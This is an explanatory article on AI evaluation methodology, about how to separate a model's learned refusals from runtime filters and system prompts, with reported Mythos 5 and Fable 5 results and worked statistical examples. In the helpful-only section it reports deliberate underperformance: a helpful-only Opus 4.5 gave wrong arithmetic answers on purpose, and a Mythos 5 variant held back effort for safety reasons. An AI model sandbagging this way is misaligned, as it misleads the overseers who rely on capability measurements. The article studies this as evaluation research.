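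Mythos 5 also refuses most malicious tasks when it works as an agent. Anthropic gave it 61 malicious programming requests, ten times each, and it refused 90.25 per cent. On 112 harmful tasks that involved operating a computer, it refused 85.71 per cent. The programming test included the usual system prompt for Anthropic's coding tool, so some of the refusals in that test may depend on the prompt. Fable's filters didn't cause any of the refusals, because Anthropic left Fable 5 out of both tests. The company says including it would "conflate safeguards interventions with the model's own response."

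### Why the pair can't explain the refusals they share

Suppose the model refuses a share m of some set of requests without any filter, and the filter stops a share f of the rest. If every stopped request counts as a refusal, the difference between the guarded and unguarded refusal rates is

f × (1 − m)

A small difference in refusal rates between Fable 5 and Mythos 5 can mean that the filters do little or that the model already refuses nearly everything. Suppose a filter stops 95 per cent of the requests the model would otherwise answer. If the model alone refuses 90 per cent of requests, the filter raises the refusal rate to 99.5 per cent, a difference of only 9.5 points. If the model alone refuses none, the same filter makes a difference of 95 points.

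Requests that the model would refuse in both configurations don't contribute to the difference between them. Mythos 5's score shows how many such requests there are, but comparing the two configurations can't show where those refusals came from. Pretraining, refusal examples and later preference training could each have contributed, and both configurations include all of their effects. To separate those effects, we need a model with different weights.

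### When another model finishes the work

Anthropic's tests also show that Opus 4.8 can produce much of the output attributed to "Fable 5". On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in attacking flaws in a browser's code, Fable's cybersecurity safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns. Anthropic concludes that Fable performs almost the same as Opus on such tasks and reports no separate cybersecurity scores for it. Because the flags come late, a short test might end before the filter acts.

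In a separate set of about 440 investigations, an AI investigator tried to get each model to cooperate with misuse while the production classifiers were on. Fable 5 seemed less open to misuse than Opus 4.8 overall, but requests fell back to Opus in more than half of the conversation transcripts. The result is therefore good evidence of how the whole system behaves, but much weaker evidence of how readily Fable's own weights refuse.

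On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of practical programming tasks, Mythos 5 scored 88.0 per cent, Fable 5 84.3 and Opus 4.8 82.7. In 20.9 per cent of Fable's attempts, a filter intervened and Opus completed the rest of the task.

If those attempts had scored the usual Opus average and the others the usual Mythos average, Fable would have scored about 86.9 per cent. Its actual score was 2.6 points lower. The flagged tasks may have been harder than average, or a model may do worse when it takes over halfway through another model's work. Chance could also explain part of the gap. In any case, we can't predict a guarded system's score from how often it switches and each model's average score.

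On SWE-bench Verified, another programming test, the two configurations scored 95.5 and 95 per cent, so the filters probably made little difference there.

### How independent benchmarkers counted the fallbacks

Outside testers could use Fable 5 but not Mythos 5, so they couldn't switch the filters off. They had to decide whether to count an Opus answer as Fable's. DeepLearning.AI, an education company, collected their decisions in *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*.

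Artificial Analysis, which combines ten tests into an Intelligence Index, included the fallback answers in its score. Opus answered about 8 per cent of the tasks, and the combined system came first with 64.9. This score is fair for someone buying the service, but it doesn't measure one set of weights.

Vals AI, another testing organisation, scored the same system both ways:

| Test | Counting Opus answers | Counting every refusal as a failure |
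|---|---|---|
| Vals Index, overall | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 93.18% | 55.56% |

The overall index hardly changes because most of its tasks rarely trigger the filters. On the science questions, Fable falls from second place to 94th. The 37.6-point gap between the two scores comes from questions that Fable's filters blocked and Opus then answered correctly. Opus therefore supplied about 40 per cent of the combined system's correct answers.

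The filter reacted to more than a third of GPQA Diamond, but the combined score is only about a point below the 94.1 per cent that Anthropic reports for Mythos 5 with no filters. The difference is small because Opus is also good at these questions, so the combined score alone doesn't show how often the filter reacted.

This also makes Fable's 0.01 per cent refusal rate on harmless requests harder to interpret. Rerouted questions still get an answer, so harmless questions could often trigger the filter even though the refusal rate is very low. Vals AI reported that Fable refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions.

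Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks with checkable results, separated the tasks that Fable handled alone from those in which Opus took part. This required searching the logs, because Anthropic's coding tool didn't mark the switch in the answer itself. Fable passed 22.8 per cent of the tasks it handled alone, 17.6 per cent of those involving Opus, and 22.0 per cent overall. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 23.8 per cent on the tasks that Fable handled alone and 24.0 per cent overall.

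These figures are not quite consistent. The testers also reported that Fable refused about 35 per cent of tasks, but if 35 per cent had been diverted, the combined pass rate would have been 21.0. A rate of 22.0 implies that only about 15 per cent were diverted. The percentages may refer to different sets of tasks.

Even a score based only on the tasks the model completed doesn't reliably estimate its performance without filters, because the filters remove science and security questions far more often than others. A tester would also need the unfiltered model's results on the removed tasks, which the public version doesn't provide.

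### Helpful-only models

Developers use helpful-only models to find out what a model could do if it didn't refuse. Anthropic tested a helpful-only variant of Mythos 5 in two simulated influence operations. The variant met 67.1 per cent of the success criteria on average when the task was to discourage people from voting, and 46.8 per cent when it was to inflame political divisions. The fully trained model refused both tasks almost from the first turn. This difference came from training rather than a filter, so comparing Fable 5 with Mythos 5 would not have revealed it.

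A 2026 study gives several reasons to think that an unguarded variant differs from the original model in more than its refusals. The study tested helpful-only versions of Claude Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, along with two models based on Alibaba's Qwen: Jinx 32B and a 35-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 edited to stop it from refusing.

The helpful-only Sonnet 4.5 still often declined StrongREJECT prompts, and Opus 4.5 did so to some extent. A developer that counts these refusals as failures will underestimate what the models can do.

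Other models, including Jinx and the helpful-only Sonnet 4.5, complied with harmful requests. But when the researchers asked them about the responses they had just given, they often expressed regret and called the responses inappropriate. So the new training had changed whether these models answered harmful requests, but it hadn't made their other statements about such requests consistent with answering them.

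Most of the helpful-only models also kept helping with harmful requests under a system prompt that told them to refuse, although they could follow other system prompts. They had learned to comply, whereas Mistral 7B had merely learned little refusal and refused far more once it had its guardrail prompt. A developer who used a helpful-only model to measure how well a safety prompt works by itself would probably conclude that the prompt hardly works.

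The Qwen-based models had also kept their starting models' political censorship. The researchers asked about subjects that are sensitive for the Chinese Communist Party and counted both refusals and answers that took the party's side. These are the results with reasoning turned on:

| Model | Refused | Took the party's side |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 35B, original | 21.0% | 72.5% |
| Qwen 3.5 35B, edited | 0.0% | 96.5% |
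| Jinx 32B | 5.0% | 50.0% |
| Opus 4.5, helpful-only | 0.0% | 0.0% |

After the edit, Qwen no longer refused, but the total share of censored responses rose slightly, from 93.5 to 96.5 per cent. Someone who counted only refusals would conclude that the edited model was free of censorship. Naseh and colleagues encountered the same problem with DeepSeek-R1.

Other changes had no obvious connection to refusing. Jinx sometimes recommended crimes in reply to ordinary questions. Most of the models agreed with users who described delusions. In an arithmetic test where a good score would interfere with a goal in the system prompt, the helpful-only Opus 4.5 deliberately gave wrong answers much more often than the ordinary version. This is a particular problem because the helpful-only model is meant for measuring capabilities.

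The researchers also trained their own compliant models, which had many of the same flaws. When they replaced the compliance data with the same amount of harmless data, the models still rarely complied with harmful requests and showed no flagrant misalignment. The flaws therefore seem to come from learning to comply rather than from further training in general. They aren't inevitable, since a different training method reduced most of them. However, agreement with delusions remained common, and one version did worse on the arithmetic test.

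Anthropic found milder signs of the same thing in its helpful-only Mythos 5. A grading model looked for refusals and deliberate underperformance in the variant's work on biology tests, and a researcher read the nine transcripts it flagged. In six, the variant considered refusing but then made a full attempt. In two, its reasoning included safety as a motive for not trying too hard. Anthropic also found that the variant often recognised that it shouldn't cooperate with misuse but cooperated anyway.

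Anthropic doesn't think this affected its conclusions much, because the hesitation rarely seemed to make the work worse and several of the most important tests involved harmless tasks. That is reasonable for these tests. But the variant came from an earlier stage of training than the final Mythos 5, so some of the difference between a helpful-only model and its released counterpart may come from that gap in training. Anthropic expected the two to have similar capabilities but didn't compare them directly.

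### Reporting results before and after mitigation

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, proposed that developers test a model before and after adding mitigations, which include refusal training, filters and anything else that reduces harmful help, and report both results. The first test estimates what someone could do with the model if its safeguards failed, and the second measures how well the safeguards work.

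They argue that each result changes the meaning of the other:

| | Reliably refuses dangerous requests | Often complies |
|---|---|---|
| **No dangerous capabilities found** | Probably safe to offer, even as open weights | May be safe now, but later models will need better safeguards |
| **Dangerous capabilities found** | May be safe behind a restricted API, but not as open weights | Not ready for any release |

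Few developers reported enough to fill in this table. Bowen and colleagues found that Google had tested Gemini 1.5 only after mitigation, while Anthropic had tested earlier Claude models only in a "low-refusal" version, without saying how often that version refused. OpenAI's report on o1 was the best example of testing both variants. Meta described some Llama 3.1 tests as "without guardrails", yet the models still refused. We would expect this if Meta had removed runtime guardrails and left the learned refusals in place, though we can't tell from the label alone what it removed.

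Their own demonstration couldn't compare the two versions of a commercial model either, because outsiders had no access to the earlier ones. Instead, they estimated capability from about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions mild enough for released models to answer, and measured compliance on 39 more dangerous open-ended ones. GPT-4o and o1 both got 70 to 75 per cent of the multiple-choice questions right, but GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous requests and o1 with only 10 to 15 per cent. The example shows why both measurements matter, but it used few dangerous questions and didn't test how much any single safeguard contributed.

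A more basic difficulty with the proposal, which Bowen and colleagues acknowledge, is that a model from "before mitigation" may never have existed. Developers often train for helpfulness and refusal together. When the two kinds of example are mixed, as in Bianchi and colleagues' data, the model never reaches a point where it has learned everything except refusal. In such cases, Bowen and colleagues say, the developer has to build a helpful-only model for the test.

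Retraining without the refusal examples doesn't fully solve this. In the 2026 study, some pretrained models often refused harmful requests after training on only harmless maths problems. A "before mitigation" model could therefore be one with no refusal training, which may still refuse, or one that never refuses, probably because it was trained to comply.

A single adapter makes the comparison easier, because its starting model existed before the adapter and is usually still available. That starting model may already have had other safety training, so the comparison shows only what this adapter changed.

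Bowen and colleagues argue that even when one result is good, the other still helps developers prepare for more capable models and for safeguards that fail. They are responding to the objection that one good result should be enough, since it may not matter whether a model refuses if it can't do anything dangerous. They acknowledge that a helpful-only model is worth stealing, so they recommend strict limits on access to it.

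The proposal is more useful for policy than for finding the cause of a refusal. Its two results can show that a released system is safer than a helpful-only model, but not why, because the released system may have different weights, a safety prompt and several filters. Anthropic's June tests come closer to separating these effects, since the influence scenarios compared two sets of weights and the policy tests compared two configurations of the same weights. But the tests used different requests, so we can't combine their results to calculate each safeguard's share of refusals.

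## How can a comparison separate learned refusals from runtime guardrails?

A tester who controls the whole system can send the same requests through every combination of safeguards. An adapter, a system prompt and a filter, each on or off, give eight combinations. The tester keeps everything else fixed, including the starting model, sampling settings, maximum response length and method of counting refusals. If the developer has already merged the adapter into the model, the tester also needs a copy of the starting model to test without the adapter.

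Each cell needs both harmful and harmless requests, and the harmful ones should include some that the starting model tends to answer. If the model already refuses 98 per cent of the harmful requests, no safeguard can add more than 2 percentage points.

For single questions, four runs of the model are enough to fill all eight cells. The tester records the filter's verdict on every request and response without letting it block anything. The refusals in a filter-on cell are then the model's own refusals plus the responses the filter would have blocked. This shortcut doesn't work for long conversations, because a block changes the rest of the conversation.

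### A worked example with eight cells

The figures in this table are invented. They show the percentage of harmless requests that a system refuses, so every refusal counted is a false refusal.

| Adapter | System prompt | Filter | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | Off | 2% |
| Off | On | Off | 10% |
| Off | Off | On | 6% |
| Off | On | On | 14% |
| On | Off | Off | 30% |
| On | On | Off | 34% |
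| On | Off | On | 33% |
| On | On | On | 37% |

Suppose a developer compares only two cells, one with all three safeguards on and one with the runtime guardrails (the prompt and the filter) off. Refusals fall from 37 to 30 per cent. The prompt and the filter therefore add 7 points to this adapter's refusal rate, but the comparison doesn't show where the other 30 points come from. The developer also needs the starting model's refusal rate, which is 2 per cent. The three safeguards together add 35 points, and 28 of those remain when the prompt and the filter are off.

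The safeguards also overlap. Alone, the adapter adds 28 points, the prompt 8 and the filter 4, a total of 40, but together they add only 35. Out of 100 requests, the prompt stops 8 more alone and 4 more when the adapter is attached, so the adapter must already refuse the other 4. The filter stops 4 more alone and 3 more with the adapter, which accounts for the remaining point of overlap.

Because of this overlap, each safeguard's apparent share depends on when the tester removes it:

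| Safeguard | Points lost if removed first | Points lost if removed last | Average over all six orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter | 23 | 28 | 25.5 |
| System prompt | 4 | 8 | 6.0 |
| Filter | 3 | 4 | 3.5 |

If the tester removes the adapter first, the prompt and the filter still stop the 5 requests that they share with it, so refusals fall by only 23 points. If the tester removes the adapter last, those 5 requests are credited to it. The averages split each shared request equally between the safeguards that would have stopped it, and they add up to 35. Game theorists call this kind of average the Shapley value.

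A developer usually needs one of the other figures rather than the average. Deleting the prompt and the filter would leave the 28 points, while detaching the adapter and keeping the guardrails should cut refusals by 23 points, from 37 to 14 per cent.

This arithmetic works only if adding a safeguard never turns a refusal into an answer. But two of the chat models that Leidinger and Rogers tested refused more without a safety prompt, so the tester should compare individual requests across the cells as well as the totals.

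Safeguards can also depend on each other. In a second invented system, the adapter has learned to refuse mainly when given the safety prompt that appeared in its training data. The starting model refuses 2 per cent of requests, the adapter alone 5, the prompt alone 10, and the two together 34. Removing the prompt lowers refusals by 29 points, and removing the adapter lowers them by 24. Those drops total 53 points, although the two safeguards together added only 32. A tester who removed only the prompt would conclude that the adapter had learned almost nothing. Testing all four combinations shows that most of the refusals need both the adapter and the prompt.

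### A control adapter

In the first example, training the adapter added 28 points, but the refusal examples in its data may not have caused all of the increase. Fine-tuning can change how often a model refuses even when the data contains no refusals, as it did with Heimann and Jacob's maths adapter. Goel and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless instruction data made a model's responses more harmful in several of 11 safety categories.

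To measure this side effect, the tester trains a control adapter from the same starting model, with the same rank, settings and ordinary examples, but without the refusals. The difference between the two adapters is the effect of the refusal examples.

The choice of baseline can change the conclusion. Suppose a developer adds refusals to Heimann and Jacob's maths data, and the resulting model refuses 95 per cent of the harmful prompts and 20 per cent of the harmless ones. The starting model's rates are almost the same (95.5 and 19.8 per cent), so the refusal examples seem to have had no effect. Compared with the adapter trained on maths alone (81.0 and 7.3 per cent), however, they added 14 percentage points on harmful prompts and about 13 on harmless ones, preventing both a loss of correct refusals and a reduction in false ones.

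A tester can build the control by deleting the refusals or by replacing them with the same number of ordinary examples. Deletion leaves a smaller dataset and fewer training steps, which could affect the result. Replacement keeps the number of steps equal but adds training on ordinary examples. Running both would show whether the choice matters. If the data contains only refusals, deletion leaves nothing to train on, so the tester has to use replacements.

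The control adds a third adapter setting, which raises the number of cells from eight to twelve. If twelve is too many, the most useful cell to add is the control adapter with both runtime guardrails off.

### Refused tasks in a capability score

Refusals also complicate tests of what a model can do. In another invented example, a model given 100 tasks refuses 20, solves 60 and fails the other 20.

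- If refusals count as failures, the score is 60/100, or 60 per cent.
- If the tester drops the refused tasks, the score is 60/80, or 75 per cent.

The first score measures what a user gets from the system, while the second measures how well the model did on the tasks it attempted. The second score is a good estimate of the model's ability without refusals only if the refused tasks are about as hard as the others.

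Without that assumption, we can still set limits. If the model would have failed all 20 refused tasks, its ability without refusals is 60 per cent, and if it would have solved them all, its ability is 80 per cent. For n tasks, of which the model solves s and refuses r, the limits are

s/n and (s + r)/n

so the uncertainty is exactly as wide as the share of tasks refused.

These limits assume that removing the refusals wouldn't change the results on the 80 attempted tasks. That assumption is reasonable if a filter caused the refusals and the tester switches it off. It is less reliable for a helpful-only model, which may differ from the original in more than its refusals.

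Dropping refused tasks can even reverse a comparison. Suppose that a filter caused all 20 refusals, and that the same model without the filter solves the same 60 tasks plus 10 of the 20 refused ones. The unfiltered model solves ten more tasks but scores lower, at 70 per cent (70 of 100) against the filtered system's 75 per cent (60 of 80). It would be fairer to report 75 per cent for both systems on the 80 tasks that both attempted, and to report the unfiltered model's 10 out of 20 separately.

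### System prompts that the template adds

A chat template is the code that turns a conversation into the text a model reads. Some templates insert a default system prompt if the tester doesn't supply one. Lu and colleagues print the official templates they used for fine-tuning. The Qwen2.5 template includes the system prompt "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. You are a helpful assistant." The Llama 3 8B template has no system prompt. A tester who uses these templates without supplying a system prompt will therefore still be running Qwen with one, but not Llama.

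Qwen's default doesn't mention safety, but a neutral prompt can still affect refusals, as it did with Pythia 12B.

The default can also affect what an adapter learns. When Lu and colleagues trained LoRA adapters for Qwen, this template put the same system prompt in every training example. Removing that prompt for a test would give the adapter a format that was absent from its training data. The label "no system prompt" is too vague, since it could mean a default prompt, an empty one or none at all. The simplest check is to print the complete text the model receives for one request in each cell and save it with the results. If the template has a default, the tester should run the model both with and without it.

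### Keeping filter events separate

A block notice that begins with "I'm sorry" looks just like a learned refusal. To keep them apart, the tester can record several things for each request:

- the model's own response, even if the user never sees it
- the filter's verdict, and whether it concerned the request or the response
- the text that the user received, and which model wrote it

The last item matters in systems like Fable 5, where another model may answer a blocked request. With all these records, the tester can also find the requests that both the filter and the model would have refused (the overlaps in the first worked example).

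### Searching for refusal phrases

The easiest way to count refusals is to search the responses for stock phrases. Lu and colleagues counted false refusals this way. For a related measure, the probability of refusing, they list openings that include "No,", "Sorry" and "It is illegal".

A list like this counts some helpful answers as refusals and misses some actual refusals. "No," is also a normal way to begin a helpful answer to a yes-or-no question. In an example from Kim and Kim, a Llama trained on reasons alone responds to a question about blowing up a house with "It is highly illegal and dangerous." A search for "It is illegal" would miss this because of the word "highly." García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025), in *Refusal Steering*, give an example with no refusal phrase, in which a Qwen model avoids a political question by repeating the government's position.

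These errors are most damaging when they differ between cells. If one adapter learned from stock refusals and another from reasons alone, a phrase search could make the second look far less safe even if both declined the same requests. Heimann and Jacob used a judge model partly for this reason, and they chose one from a different family than the model under test.

### Checking the judge

A judge model can recognise a refusal by its meaning, but a tester still has to check the judge's accuracy. Kim and Kim compared human raters with WildGuard, a ready-made classifier, and with their own judge model under looser and stricter instructions. All of them scored the reasons-only Llama's responses to 250 harmless prompts from XSTest and 300 from OKTest, a similar collection.

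Kim and Kim measured agreement with the human raters using Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

For example, if two raters each label half of the responses as refusals, they will agree on about 50 per cent by chance. If they actually agree on 90 per cent, kappa is 0.40/0.50, or 0.80.

| Method | Kappa | XSTest prompts answered | OKTest prompts answered |
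|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, looser instructions | 0.48 | 81% | 75% |
| Judge, stricter instructions | 0.81 | 71% | 60% |
| WildGuard | 0.60 | 79% | 68% |
| Human raters | – | 74% | 58% |

With the looser instructions, the judge counted many partial refusals as answers. It had classified 118 of 120 responses correctly with the same instructions in a separate check for the safety tests. Since a judge can do poorly on one set of responses even after doing very well on another, a tester should check it on responses to both harmful and harmless requests.

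The human check of the stricter judge also has limits. Five graduate students rated 110 responses each, with no overlap, so we don't know how often raters would disagree. All 550 responses came from a single fine-tuned model. In an eight-cell comparison, the hand-checked sample should include responses from every cell, and the raters shouldn't know which cell each response came from.

Kim and Kim's first judge, Llama 3.3 70B, had also rewritten the training responses, so their repeat scoring with GPT-5.1 is a useful check. In all four model families, the models trained on reasons alone still answered more harmless prompts than those trained with stock refusals. But some individual figures changed a lot. The Mistral model trained on request-specific reasons complied with 8 per cent of MaliciousInstruct requests according to Llama and 1 per cent according to GPT-5.1, so most of its apparent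 loss of safety on that test may come from the judge. On AdvBench, the figures were 6 and 5 per cent. The largest change on harmless prompts was for Qwen2.5 7B trained on stock refusals with reasons, whose measured compliance on OKTest fell from 55 to 41 per cent.

A judge isn't always better than a phrase search, either, as Röttger and colleagues' results for Mistral showed.

Goel and colleagues report that both of their risk scorers had a rank correlation of at least 0.95 with human judgments of harmfulness. This doesn't show that either scorer could count refusals, because a response can be harmless without being a refusal, as an ordinary recipe is.

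A judge that makes the same errors in every cell still shrinks the differences between cells. Suppose a judge catches 90 per cent of refusals and mistakes 5 per cent of answers for refusals. In the first worked example, the starting model's measured refusal rate would be 6.7 per cent instead of 2 per cent, and the adapter's would be 30.5 per cent instead of 30 per cent. The adapter's effect would appear to be about 24 points instead of 28.

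Removing a safeguard can turn full refusals into partial ones, so the tester should report two rates for each cell, one for full refusals and one for full and partial refusals combined. If the two rates lead to different conclusions, the tester should say so.

### Several seeds

Retraining an adapter with a different random seed usually changes its refusal rate. In Heimann and Jacob's experiment, the refusal rate on harmful prompts after training with equal weighting had a standard deviation of 4.3 points over five seeds. With that much variation, two runs that differ only in seed would be about 5 points apart on average, so comparing a single run of each adapter gives weak evidence for a 5-point effect.

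Heimann and Jacob reduced this noise by pairing their runs. Within each seed, every weighting used the same sample of maths problems, so an unusual sample affected all of them. Equal weighting beat ordinary training by an average of 4.8 points. The t statistic (the average difference divided by its standard error) was 3.10, and the p-value (the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no real effect) was about 0.036. Without the pairing, using only the variation within each method, t falls to about 2.3.

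In an eight-cell comparison, the tester can likewise train the refusal adapter and the control adapter for each seed on the same ordinary examples in the same order, and then compare the two.

### Paired results for the same requests

Every cell uses the same requests, so they are paired as well. Suppose the first worked example used 100 harmless requests, and the system with only the adapter refused 30 while the system with all three safeguards refused 37. If we treat these as results from two separate sets of requests, the p-value is about 0.29, which is very weak evidence of a difference.

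The paired results are much more informative. If the same 30 requests led to refusals both times, then 7 requests switched from an answer to a refusal and none switched back. McNemar's test uses only the requests that switched. If the guardrails made no difference, each switch would be equally likely to go in either direction, so the probability that all 7 go the same way is

2 × (1/2)⁷ ≈ 0.016

The totals alone don't determine this result. If 15 requests had switched to refusals and 8 had switched to answers, the totals would still be 30 and 37, but the p-value would be about 0.21. Readers can't tell these cases apart if a report gives only the refusal rates.

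Some switches happen even when the safeguards stay the same, as in Nguyen and colleagues' two runs of the same model. Running one of the eight cells twice shows how many switches to expect from run-to-run variation.

McNemar's test also covers only the adapter that the tester trained. A small p-value is evidence that the guardrails change how this adapter's system responds to requests like these. It doesn't show that another adapter trained on the same data would behave the same way, so any claim about the training data needs results from adapters trained with several random seeds.
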